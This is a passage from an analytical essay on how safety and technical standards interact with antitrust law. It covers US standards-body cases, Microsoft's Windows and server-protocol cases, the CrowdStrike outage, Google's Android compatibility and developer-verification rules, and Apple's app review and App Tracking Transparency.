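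An excluded rival brought the next important case, *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1961. The rival made gas heaters. According to its complaint, a trade association refused its burner a seal of approval after tests that were not objective and that its competitors influenced, and two gas distributors then refused to supply gas for the burner. The trial court dismissed the complaint before hearing evidence, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Court treated an agreement to refuse gas as illegal in itself, without weighing possible benefits, and required the manufacturer to allege only a violation and its own losses.

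Courts later moved to the more tolerant rule of reason, because a sound safety standard can help buyers and give competitors a common target. Brennan's opinion in the conduit case kept part of the older suspicion. Competitors who merely agree on a standard usually face the rule of reason, but those who act together to enforce it face stricter scrutiny. Customers can still choose other burners when a list of approved ones is merely published, but not when the gas companies refuse to supply gas to any burner that isn't on it.

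Even an agreement among competitors not to deal with another company may now withstand an antitrust challenge if its purpose is safety. Shearman & Sterling's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Antitrust Lawsuit Against Football Helmet Manufacturers* describes a case in which helmet makers would not sell certified helmets with another company's accessory attached. The court declined to treat the refusal as an automatically illegal boycott because the makers were concerned about the safety of their product.

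Under the rule of reason, a challenger must prove market power and show that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. An organisation that covers a whole industry usually has market power. The effect on competition is harder to prove, as Eliason Corp., a Michigan maker of walk-in coolers and freezers, found. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Eliason Corp. v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1977), Eliason sued in April 1971. The defendants included the National Sanitation Foundation, which set and tested standards for equipment that affects public health, and six actual or potential competitors of Eliason. Eliason accused them of a conspiracy that led buyers to shun manufacturers without the foundation's approval.

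Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Eliason Corporation v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980), a challenger can win by showing either that the organisation barred it from approval on a basis that discriminated between it and its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Eliason lost its appeal nine years after filing suit. By Hovenkamp's account, the foundation's standards gave every manufacturer objectively reasonable requirements to meet before marketing a product, and gave states criteria for their own safety rules.

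This test works well for rigged votes and false interpretations but poorly for fixed compliance costs, which burden small companies most. A uniform audit requirement, for example, does not formally discriminate against anyone. A start-up that cannot afford the audit would have to argue that the requirement is manifestly unreasonable, and courts usually defer to the experts who write standards.

### The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act

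The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the antitrust risk for organisations that develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Federal guidance cited in the Act defines consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous. The organisation must consider objections fairly and tell each objector what it decided and why.

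Courts must judge a qualifying organisation's standards work under the rule of reason. That work includes interpreting a standard, as Hardin did, and using it to certify products. If the organisation notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting the work, and then loses a lawsuit over activity the notice covers, it pays only actual damages, interest and legal costs instead of triple damages.

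The Act is much narrower than an antitrust exemption. Companies can still sue the organisation, and courts can still order it to change its conduct. The Act does not protect price fixing or dividing up markets.

Companies that help write a standard still face triple damages, because the Act excludes participants from its definition of a standards development organisation. The Act would not have helped Allied. It might have spared ASME the tripling, but only if ASME's procedures had qualified, which is doubtful because one chairman could answer for the whole society. Congress partly addressed Powell's complaint that ASME faced a far larger bill than the companies behind the scheme, but left White's concern about honest experts unresolved, because their employers still risk triple damages.

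### Votes, reasons, appeals and tests

NFPA limited each interest to a third of the seats on its expert panel, but it had no such limit at the annual meeting, where the steel group won. A balanced panel is of little use if a later vote can overturn its decision. NFPA amended its rules after the Boston meeting to prevent a repeat. ASME had the opposite problem in the boiler case, because Hardin could answer the inquiry without any vote.

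The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) calls it ethical for people with a commercial interest to participate if the committee is equally balanced and members disclose their interests and act in good faith. Hardin would have had to disclose not only his employer's name but also the decisive fact that he had helped write the question he was answering. A rule that removed him from the case would have been safer.

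Written reasons can expose a bad decision if the affected company sees them. The appeals court could tell from the two paragraphs of Hardin's answer alone that a ban on time delays did not follow from the requirement to cut off the fuel at a certain water level. Hydrolevel could have made the same point in 1971 if ASME had sent it a copy. At the Boston meeting, the steel group's voters gave no reasons that Carlon could have answered.

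Both organisations heard appeals, with poor results. ASME sent Hydrolevel's complaint to the subcommittee that James now chaired. NFPA's board was less compromised, but it let the vote stand because nobody had broken the letter of the rules. Carlon had just begun selling its conduit and faced a three-year wait for the next edition, so it then asked for a temporary amendment to admit the product sooner. An NFPA subcommittee refused because it did not consider the matter urgent enough.

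The electrical code listed the kinds of conduit that builders could use, so the maker of a new material had to win a vote that its competitors could attend. Performance criteria would have allowed any conduit that met set limits on properties such as strength and toxic smoke. Experts might still have disagreed about how much smoke was too much, but they would have been arguing about the hazard, and steel conduit would have had to meet the same limits.

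Performance criteria are not enough to protect a manufacturer if a competitor decides what they mean. The boiler code already specified a result, cutting off the fuel at a certain water level, and Hardin used it to object to Hydrolevel's design. Part 68 protected telephone manufacturers better because the FCC, which sold no telephones, decided who had met its limits.

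## Microsoft Windows: distribution contracts and access for rival software

In the 1990s Microsoft could exclude a rival on its own, whereas the steel and boiler companies had needed a committee's authority. It could do so because it owned Windows, the operating system on nearly every personal computer (PC), and set the terms on which PC makers and software companies used it. Its disputed contracts had little to do with safety, but they show how much a company can gain from controlling access to a product that its rivals depend on. Microsoft's later dispute with makers of security software also concerned control over access to Windows.

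### The applications barrier to entry

An operating system runs a computer's basic functions and provides other programs with ready-made routines, known as application programming interfaces (APIs). For example, a developer can call a Windows API to draw a box on the screen instead of writing the code to do it. Operating systems have different APIs, so adapting a program from one system to another takes time and money.

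In *United States v. Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit (2001) agreed with the trial court that Windows had more than 95% of the market for Intel-compatible PC operating systems, and that an "applications barrier to entry" protected its position. The barrier exists because most buyers prefer an operating system that already has many applications, and most developers prefer to write for one that already has many users. Windows had more than 70,000 applications. IBM's rival system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak, and its trouble attracting developers seriously held it back.

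Microsoft objected that nobody needs 70,000 applications. The court answered that buyers also consider which programs they may want later and how soon they will get new versions of the ones they have. Microsoft also argued that the barrier was only a sign of Windows' popularity and that every company had to spend money to attract developers. But the barrier would protect Windows even against a better system, and Microsoft had never faced one like it, because no dominant rival had so many users and applications when Microsoft entered the market. Later versions of Windows kept the old APIs, so existing applications took little work to carry over.

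No regulation had created this moat, so repealing regulations would not have removed it. The threat to it came from middleware, software that runs on an operating system but offers developers its own APIs. Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java were both middleware that ran on several operating systems. If enough developers wrote for them instead of for Windows, buyers could choose an operating system on quality and price alone. Neither product was close to that point, and Microsoft tried to keep them from getting the users they would need to reach it.

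### Contracts that kept Navigator and Java from users

Microsoft restricted rivals' use of the two most efficient ways to distribute a browser, which were having PC makers install it and having internet providers include it with their software.

Microsoft's Windows licences prohibited PC makers from removing the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer, and from changing what buyers saw when they first started the computer. PC makers could still add Netscape's Navigator, but beginners who saw two browsers might call the support line to ask which to use, and those calls were expensive. Hewlett-Packard wrote to Microsoft in 1997 that it would prefer another supplier if it had one.

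Microsoft argued that its copyright in Windows gave it the right to impose these terms. The court replied that owning a baseball bat doesn't excuse what the owner does with it. Microsoft also argued that the limits preserved Windows as a "stable and consistent platform", which was the closest it came to a safety argument. But moving icons did not change the code, and Microsoft's only evidence was one of its own documents about confused users. PC makers already had good reason to avoid confusing users, because they paid for the resulting support calls.

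Microsoft had exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America. In return for a place on the Windows desktop, the providers agreed to promote only Internet Explorer and to keep Navigator below a set share of the software they shipped, typically 25%. Microsoft's only explanation for the deals was that it wanted developers to stay focused on Windows APIs. The court saw this as a wish to preserve its monopoly and did not accept it as a benefit to competition.

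Microsoft gave dozens of software developers early versions of Windows and technical information on condition that they made Internet Explorer their default browser. In 1997, when Apple was in steep decline, Microsoft threatened to cancel the Macintosh version of Office. In response, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser and to keep rival browsers' icons off the desktop.

Microsoft deceived Java developers about the programming tools it gave them. It led them to believe that the resulting programs would run on any operating system, but the tools added instructions that worked properly only with Microsoft's version of Java for Windows. One internal document listed the goal as "Kill cross-platform Java". Microsoft also threatened to withhold support from the chipmaker Intel unless it stopped helping Sun.

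The court did not condemn everything that hurt Netscape or Sun:

| Area | Unlawful | Not shown to be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| PC makers | Bans on removing icons, changing the first start-up or promoting rivals on the desktop | Ban on programs that automatically replaced the Windows desktop |
| Browser design | Leaving Internet Explorer off the menu for removing programs; mixing its code with Windows code | Opening Internet Explorer for a few functions when the user had chosen another browser |
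| Internet providers | Desktop placement in return for exclusive promotion | Free browser, free customizing kit and payments for new users |
| Websites | None | Promotional deals |
| Software developers | Requiring Internet Explorer or Microsoft's Java as the default | Low prices and free technical help |
| Apple | Exclusive browser deal | None |
| Java | Misleading developers; threatening Intel | A faster version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's |

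Microsoft could give its browser away and build a faster Java because competition is supposed to produce low prices and better products. Its website deals were not found unlawful because nobody had proved that they substantially reduced the use of Navigator. Microsoft's general appeal to stability had failed, but it successfully defended overriding the user's browser choice by giving a specific technical reason. Windows functions such as the help system relied on features Navigator lacked, and the government did not rebut this.

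The government only had to show that Navigator and Java were plausible threats to the applications barrier and that excluding such threats could help preserve a monopoly. It did not have to prove that either would have overcome the barrier, because nobody could reconstruct how the market would have developed without Microsoft's conduct. The court wanted stronger evidence before splitting Microsoft in two, and it vacated the trial judge's order to do so. It also sent back the claim that bundling the browser with Windows was illegal in itself, to be analyzed under the rule of reason, because adding functions to an operating system often benefits users.

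Microsoft then settled with the federal government and nine states. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) barred Microsoft from retaliating against PC makers that promoted rivals and from making most exclusive deals. It also required Microsoft to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends* (2011) reported that the judgment had expired, after extensions that Microsoft agreed to because of problems with its documentation.

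### The server protocols Microsoft withheld

Office networks use work group servers to share files and printers and to control what each employee can access. In September 1998 Sun asked Microsoft for the documentation it needed to build servers that worked fully with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for organizing Windows networks. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the European Commission that December.

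Sun needed the specifications of Microsoft's protocols, the rules by which PCs and servers exchange messages. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), an official summary of the case, says these specifications did not include the source code of Windows. Microsoft had disclosed similar information for earlier versions through a licence to AT&T. By most measures, Microsoft now had 60% to 75% of the work group server market. The Commission found that customers valued security and reliability, but gave them less weight than they otherwise would have because Microsoft's servers worked so much better with Windows PCs. On that evidence, withholding the specifications could have steered customers towards less secure servers.

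In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to disclose the protocols on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to any company that wanted to build a competing server system. It also ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player.

Microsoft appealed and mostly lost. The Court of First Instance (2007), now called the General Court, held that a dominant company may have to license even protected technology under three conditions. Rivals in a neighbouring market must be unable to do without the technology, the refusal to license it must threaten to eliminate effective competition there, and the refusal must prevent a new product that customers would want. The court found that the Commission had shown all three. To sell, rivals' servers had to work with Windows networks "on an equal footing" with Microsoft's own servers. But the court struck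 down part of the enforcement plan because the Commission had no power to give an outside trustee open-ended access to Microsoft's staff and source code at Microsoft's expense.

The price of the information mattered as much as the duty to provide it. Microsoft at first wanted 2.98% of a rival's product revenue for the documentation and 3.87% for the related patents, according to the Commission announcement reprinted in ECER's *Commission legt Microsoft boete van 899 miljoen euro op* (2008). A rival with €100 million in product revenue would have owed €6.85 million for both. From 22 October 2007, it could get the documentation for a one-time payment of €10,000 and the patents for another 0.4% of revenue, or €400,000. Competition commissioner Neelie Kroes said in a statement quoted by Out-Law News that the earlier charges had made the offer "pointless".

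The Commission penalized Microsoft for the delay, imposing €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documentation and €899 million in 2008 for unreasonable prices. Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012) reports that the General Court cut the second penalty to €860 million because the Commission had for a time let Microsoft restrict distribution of open-source products. The original fine and the two penalties totaled about €1.64 billion after the reduction.

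It is less clear that the remedy revived competition. The main beneficiary was Samba, free software that lets other operating systems provide file and print services to Windows PCs. Its developers had worked out the protocols largely without documentation, and Microsoft had cited their success as proof that rivals didn't need any. *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (Tridgell, 2007), a Samba developer's account, reports that Microsoft meanwhile settled with Sun, Novell and others for about $3.6 billion, which took two of the Commission's best-informed supporters out of the appeal. In December 2007 a new foundation obtained the documentation for Samba. Developers had to keep the documents secret but could publish the code they wrote from them. They could not accept a per-copy patent fee on free software, so they still had to avoid Microsoft's patents.

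By then, more than nine years had passed since Sun's request. CDRinfo's *Microsoft Signs Open-source Deal, Under EU Pressure* says that commercial rivals had "essentially left the market", while Samba had survived because it did not depend on sales. If so, the order set the terms of access too late to help most of the companies that needed it.

### The kernel dispute and the CrowdStrike failure

The kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where the system limits what they can access. When an application crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps working, but a serious fault in the kernel stops the whole computer. Antivirus companies still wanted their software to run in the kernel, because malware that reaches it can hide from programs outside it.

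Some of these companies altered the kernel to monitor requests from other programs. Microsoft blocked the practice in 64-bit Windows with Kernel Patch Protection, which shuts down a computer if it detects unauthorized changes. In 2006, before Windows Vista was released, Symantec and McAfee complained that the block disabled legitimate defences just as Microsoft was entering the security business. Microsoft kept the block but promised documented interfaces that would let security companies do similar work, and those companies could still install drivers, which run in the kernel without altering it.

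In December 2009, Microsoft gave the European Commission binding commitments to offer Windows users a choice of browsers. In a separate public undertaking on interoperability that month, it promised to document the Windows APIs that its own security products used and to let other companies' security products use them too. This was a promise of equal treatment and did not require Microsoft to keep any security product in the kernel.

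On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that took down 8.5 million Windows PCs and servers, according to *Microsoft’s new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident* (Warren, 2024). Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, writes that the outage hit governments and critical infrastructure and cost billions of dollars. The update was a data file that CrowdStrike's kernel driver read. CrowdStrike found that the file made the driver look for a 21st input when the software had supplied only 20. The driver then read memory out of bounds, and Windows crashed.

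Microsoft responded with the Windows Resiliency Initiative. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview, due in July 2025, of a platform that would let antivirus and similar products run in user mode "just as apps do". Redmond Channel Partner (2025) lists CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne and Sophos among the partner programme members that would receive it. A private preview is an early test, and it is unclear how many companies had moved their products out of the kernel by late 2026.

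### Whether open access caused the crash

After the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the 2009 undertaking prevented the company from walling off Windows as Apple does its own system. The claim is partly right about the danger of kernel access, which let a bug in CrowdStrike's product crash the whole computer. In user mode, the same bug would probably have crashed the product and left most of the computers running.

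But CrowdStrike had kernel access for years without causing an outage on this scale. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributes the crash to an improperly tested update. Better testing would have caught the fault, and releasing the update to a few customers first would have limited the damage.

The claim is even weaker as a matter of law. Microsoft could have moved its own security products into user mode and offered rivals the same interfaces. The undertaking only prevented it from using kernel interfaces that it denied to rivals. Microsoft's best reply is that user-mode interfaces were not good enough for serious security work, so equal treatment in practice meant giving every security vendor kernel access. That may have been true in 2009, but Microsoft was the company best placed to build better interfaces, and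 it did not preview the new platform until 2025.

### Whether closing the kernel favours Microsoft

Microsoft sells its own security software, Defender, and also decides what information the new platform will give other companies' products. A rival product that receives information about suspicious activity later than Defender, or in less detail, will stop fewer attacks, and customers may not know that Windows is the reason. Closing the kernel could therefore foreclose competition even if it also prevents crashes.

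So far this is a prediction. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services*, the head of a company that sells Microsoft products said he could see less need for other firms' security software if Microsoft's tools were powerful enough. That would be ordinary competition if Defender won on quality, but not if it won because it had better access. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, a Microsoft representative said the company would keep investing in Defender, but that he felt "very agnostic" and that Windows succeeded by offering many choices.

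The security companies have mostly supported the change. Dark Reading quotes CrowdStrike as welcoming it, while ESET made its support conditional on measurable improvements in stability. Their support is only modest evidence that the plan is fair, because they all need Microsoft's cooperation and CrowdStrike had just caused the outage. The platform might also help new companies by removing the need to write kernel code, the hardest and riskiest part of such a product.

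### What equal access would require

Microsoft would have to move Defender out of the kernel when rival products leave, or let them keep whatever access Defender retained. Defender and its rivals would also have to use the same interfaces, receive equally fast and detailed information, and have the same protection against malware that tries to switch them off. An independent laboratory could check this by running the same attacks against several products and recording what information Windows sent to each, and when.

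Rivals would need access to new interfaces before Microsoft Defender gained a long head start. The 2002 judgment required Microsoft to disclose the APIs behind a major new version of its middleware no later than the last major test release. The European order required Microsoft to disclose server protocols as soon as it had a working and sufficiently stable version. The fee for this information would also have to be low, because a fee set as a percentage of revenue can make a formal right to the information nearly worthless.

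Microsoft also has a legitimate security reason to refuse some requests, since criminals could pose as antivirus companies. The 2002 judgment let it withhold details that would compromise particular antivirus or encryption installations. For security-related interfaces, Microsoft could require an applicant to show a reasonable business need, meet its standards for a genuine and viable business, and pay for testing by an outside body it approved. The judgment required those standards to be reasonable and objective, but a small company could still lose months arguing about whether they were.

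Someone other than Microsoft would therefore have to settle disputes over who qualifies and whether the interfaces are equal. A partial model is the technical committee under the 2002 judgment, whose three software experts helped enforce the settlement. People who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could not serve unless both sides agreed to an exception.

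## Android and the iPhone: compatibility tests, app review and privacy rules

Unlike Microsoft with Windows, Google publishes Android's source code for anyone to copy and change. But it limited phone makers' freedom by licensing its most popular apps only to companies that accepted its technical standard for every Android device they sold. Apple makes its own phones, so it needs no such agreements with manufacturers. It controls which apps most iPhone owners can install and what those apps may do with personal data, and it defends both controls as protection for users.

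### Android's open code and closed apps

Google bought Android's original developer in 2005. Anyone may turn the published code into a modified version, called a fork. But the code covers only a phone's basic functions, and leaves out the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. A phone maker that wanted Google's apps had to accept a series of conditions, most of which the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Appendix E*, describes in detail:

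1. Its devices had to meet the Compatibility Definition Document, Google's list of technical requirements, and pass the Compatibility Test Suite, a free program that detects major failures.
2. It had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, which extended those requirements to all its Android devices, including any sold without Google's apps.
3. It could then license the Play Store, but only in a bundle that also included Google Search and, from 2012, the Chrome browser.
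4. Some manufacturers and network operators also received a share of Google's advertising revenue if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

The bundle also contained Google Play Services, a set of closed APIs for functions such as location and push notifications. Google estimated in 2022 that 70% to 80% of the apps in the Play Store used at least one of these APIs, though it cautioned that this figure was a poor measure of the cost of adapting an app. An app that relies on them may malfunction on a phone without them. A fork of Android therefore faced much the same applications barrier as a rival to Windows, even though its developer could copy Android's open code for free.

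The anti-fragmentation agreement made it hard for the developer of an Android fork to find a manufacturer. A company that sold even one phone with an incompatible fork risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones. Amazon tried to interest phone makers in its fork, Fire OS, but six of the largest refused, saying that using it would clearly breach their agreements with Google.

### The Google Android case

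In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for tying Search and Chrome to the Play Store, paying for exclusive installation of Search, and obstructing forks of Android. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), Android had more than 95% of the market outside China for mobile operating systems that phone makers could license. The Commission concluded that Google had used this position to protect its search engine, the source of most of its revenue.

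Preinstalling an app mattered because people tend to keep using the apps that come with a new phone. In 2016 Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices, where its search app was preinstalled, but less than 25% on Windows phones, where Microsoft's Bing was. Buyers of the two kinds of phone may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the quality of Google's search engine alone.

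Google argued that incompatible versions would ruin Android for everyone, because developers would have to write several versions of each app and buyers would find that some apps didn't work. Its favourite example was Symbian, an open-source phone system that by Google's account had 73% of the market in 2007 and almost none by 2013, after splitting into incompatible variants. Google's *Android*, a reply to the Commission's preliminary objections, added that 94% of respondents to the Commission's survey questions on fragmentation said it harmed the platform. This is good evidence that the problem was real, but the Commission had to decide whether solving it required a ban on forks sold without any Google apps.

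Google made the security argument most fully in a different dispute, over an order by India's competition regulator. Google's *The Heart of the Matter* (2023) warned that forks would not support its security features and would leave inexperienced users exposed to malware and fraud. It also said phone makers would have to produce security updates themselves, which would raise prices. The argument is partly circular, since Google licenses its apps and services only for compatible devices and so helps decide which phones have its protection. Compatible phones were not always up to date either. Google told the CMA that many manufacturers were slow to install new versions of Android on existing devices or never did.

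The Commission accepted that Google could set technical requirements for phones that carried its apps, but objected to Google enforcing them on phones that didn't. It found no credible evidence that forks would suffer technical failures. A buyer might still blame Google for a bad fork, but Google could have addressed that by reserving the names "Google" and "Android" for approved devices. The EU's General Court agreed that reserving the names would restrict competition less than shutting out forks, and Google had offered no detailed evidence that this approach would fail.

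The General Court upheld most of the decision in September 2022 but annulled the finding on exclusive payments. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022), the Commission had not shown that the payments covered a significant part of the search market. The Commission had also made mistakes in calculating whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them, and had denied Google a hearing on that calculation. The court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, about 5% less than the original.

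Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice confirmed the reduced fine, according to the court's press release, *Google Android* (2026). One of Google's arguments bears on whether its compatibility rules created a moat. Google said that phone makers would have rejected forks even without the anti-fragmentation agreements, because it could lawfully have kept its closed APIs for compatible phones. *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) does not decide whether that was true, because the court could hear appeals only on points of law. The Commission also did not have to reconstruct a market without the agreements if other evidence showed their effect. That evidence included internal documents from which the General Court concluded that Google had meant to deny incompatible forks a market.

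Events since 2018 give Google's argument some support. Google now lets phone makers sell incompatible forks in Britain and the European Economic Area alongside their approved phones, but without its apps. It also licenses Search and Chrome separately from the Play Store, and charges manufacturers a fee per device for the Play Store. Yet in 2022 the CMA found that the Play Store still accounted for at least 90% of app downloads across Android phones and Amazon's and Huawei's devices, which use Android without Google's apps. Permission to sell a fork does little for phone makers if the fork lacks the apps people want. But the remedy came seven years after the infringement began, and forks might have had a better chance in 2011, when the gap between Android's open code and Google's closed APIs was smaller.

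Under its later contracts, Google also shares Play Store revenue with some manufacturers if they make the Play Store the default and install no rival app store. In 2021, between 30% and 40% of new Android devices in Britain came with the Play Store as their only app store.

### Registering developers outside the Play Store

Android has always let people install apps from websites and independent stores, which is called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register with it and verify their identity, even if they never used the Play Store. The rule applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate from F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices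 outside China.

Google said in its announcement that it had found over 50 times more malware from sideloading sources on the internet than in the Play Store. Google (2024) had earlier reported that a new scanning feature, then running in India, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil, had identified 515,000 new malicious apps. The hazard is clearly real, although both figures are Google's own. But Google used "internet-sideloading" to mean getting apps through browsers, messaging apps and file managers, so the figures are weak evidence about stores such as F-Droid that select what they offer.

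The 515,000 apps are also better evidence for scanning than for registration, since Google caught them without knowing who had made them. Google argues for registration on the grounds that an anonymous developer whose malware it blocks can return under another name. That is plausible, although a criminal may be able to borrow or buy an identity.

In March 2026, 9to5Google reported that from 30 September certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would require registration for all apps, with a global rollout from 2027. In June, Google narrowed the first stage to apps from its own store and those run by Honor, OPPO, Samsung, Transsion, vivo and Xiaomi. According to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), students and hobbyists could share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. Other people could still install unregistered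 apps by connecting the phone to a computer and using a developer tool, or through an "advanced flow" with extra security steps.

The rule took effect on schedule in the four countries (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google plans to begin the worldwide expansion in January 2027 and eventually cover every source of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Anyone who wants to install an unverified app will have to wait 24 hours (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*).

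The wait could prevent some fraud. Many frauds depend on a caller who keeps the victim on the line and insists that the app is urgent, and a day's delay gives the victim time to think or ask someone. But honest customers may also lose interest during the wait, and the independent store would lose those sales.

Registration requires little of Play Store developers, because most had already verified their identities and Google registered over 99% of their apps automatically. Developers who distribute apps only outside the store must open a separate account. AT&T similarly required its protective box only for customers who had bought their equipment elsewhere, though that burden was much heavier. Google says that registered apps already account for a large majority of installations from outside the Play Store.

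Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that developers must pay Google a fee, accept its terms, show government identification, prove they hold the private keys that sign their apps, and list their apps' identifiers. The campaign exaggerates in claiming that nobody will be able to develop for Android without registering, since the advanced flow and the developers' tool remain. Its objection to Google's control is stronger, because Google runs the dominant app store and a small competitor's developers will now need an account with Google to reach users without a day's delay.

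F-Droid distributes apps written by volunteers, many of whom it cannot require to register with Google. In September 2025 it said that it couldn't register the apps in its own name either, because that would effectively take over the exclusive right to distribute other people's work. Keep Android Open's *Dein Handy wird bald nicht mehr dir gehören* quotes F-Droid as calling the rule an "existential threat". Whether it is one depends on how many volunteers register and how many users are willing to go through the advanced flow.

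Google could pursue the same aim without being the only registrar. Web browsers accept security certificates from many independent issuers, and Android could likewise accept identity checks from approved bodies that don't run an app store. Google would need to know only that one of these bodies had checked the developer, and it could still block apps its scans found malicious.

### Apple's app review and the Epic case

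Apple has reviewed iPhone apps and their updates since it opened the App Store in 2008. In most countries, a developer whose app fails the review has no practical way to offer ordinary iPhone users an installable version. The reviewers look for malware, fraud and misuse of personal data, but also enforce Apple's business terms. For years, those terms required games to sell digital goods through Apple's payment system, usually at a 30% commission. When Epic Games added its own payment option to *Fortnite* in August 2020, Apple removed the game and Epic sued under antitrust law.

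Epic's best evidence on security was the Mac. Mac owners can install software from anywhere, and Apple scans much of it for malware, a process called notarization, without deciding who may sell it. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, suspected that he was stretching the truth to help Apple's case. She nevertheless found in September 2021 that human review added some protection, especially against apps that trick users instead of attacking the phone, and she rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims.

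The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely upheld her decision in April 2023. Under the rule of reason, it accepted security and privacy as competitive benefits because some people buy an iPhone for its closed system. Epic then had to show that a less restrictive arrangement would work virtually as well without significantly raising Apple's costs. It proposed notarization, possibly with human review, but had not worked out how Apple would collect payment for the use of its technology.

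That reasoning relies on buyers being able to choose Android if they dislike Apple's restrictions. In the Android case, the European Commission had given much less weight to competition between the two systems, noting that Android users who switched could lose apps, data and contacts and would have to learn a new system. The cases concerned different markets, but the difficulty of switching also weakens the claim that an iPhone owner has freely chosen each of Apple's rules.

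Since March 2024 Apple has had to allow rival app stores in the EU under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. (The Commission used the same law in July 2026 to open 11 Android features to rival AI services.) Apple still puts apps from rival stores through notarization, which on the iPhone combines automated scans with some human review. Epic argued for a similar arrangement in court but could not prove its case for it. Comparing fraud and malware rates among users of the different stores would test Apple's security argument better than any evidence available at the trial.

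Epic did win one claim, under California's unfair competition law. Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In January 2024 Apple began allowing links to outside websites, but it charged up to 27% on purchases made within seven days of a customer clicking one. At the top rate, a developer owed Apple $2.70 on a $10 sale instead of $3, and would earn less than from an in-app sale if card processing cost more than 30 cents.

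Apple also showed a full-screen warning to customers who followed a link to pay outside the App Store. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had wilfully violated her order, citing messages in which employees discussed how to make the wording sound scarier. She barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases made through those links. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but held that a complete ban on commissions went too far. The employees' messages are unusually direct evidence that Apple designed the warning to protect its revenue, although an accurate warning about outside payments can protect customers.

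### App Tracking Transparency

Apple's privacy rules affected companies that did not want to compete with the App Store. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, which companies used to learn whether someone who saw an ad in one app later bought something in another. Under App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which Apple introduced in April 2021, an app must ask permission to track the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the identifier. Apple's rules also forbid substitutes such as "fingerprinting", which identifies a phone by its combination of settings and features.

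The prompt gave people a real choice, but it did not end tracking. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. Tracking companies' code was about as common as before, and nine apps used a shared method of fingerprinting. But tracking individuals had become harder, particularly for companies that obeyed the rules.

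Apple did not need to show the ATT prompt for its own advertising, because it defines tracking as combining data from different companies and personalizes App Store advertisements with data from its own services. At first this personalization was on by default. From autumn 2021 Apple asked permission in a separate message, which presented personalized advertising more favourably than the ATT prompt presented tracking. France's data protection regulator later fined Apple €8 million for using identifiers for App Store advertising without valid consent.

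Apple's definition of "tracking" cost some companies far more than others. A company with many popular services of its own can learn a lot about people without "tracking" them, while a small app must combine its data with other companies' to learn as much. Meta, which relied heavily on data from other companies' apps, estimated in February 2022 that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. Meta was campaigning against the rule when it made this estimate.

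Apple's advertising business meanwhile grew. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported figures from Branch, a measurement company, showing that Apple's share of iPhone app downloads that followed a click on an advertisement had risen from 17% to 58% in a year. Some of that increase probably reflects better measurement of Apple's advertisements than of its rivals', since ATT made it harder to credit a download to an advertisement on Facebook. But advertisers decide where to spend partly on the basis of such measurements, so better measurement was itself an advantage for Apple.

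The French competition authority had refused to suspend ATT before its introduction because it held that even a dominant company may set rules to protect its users' privacy. In March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for how the company had implemented ATT between April 2021 and July 2023. The ATT prompt did not meet the legal requirements for consent, so app publishers generally had to show a second request. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, although they could refuse it with a single response. The authority found that this burden was unnecessary and fell most heavily on small publishers, who depend on advertising and have little data of their own.

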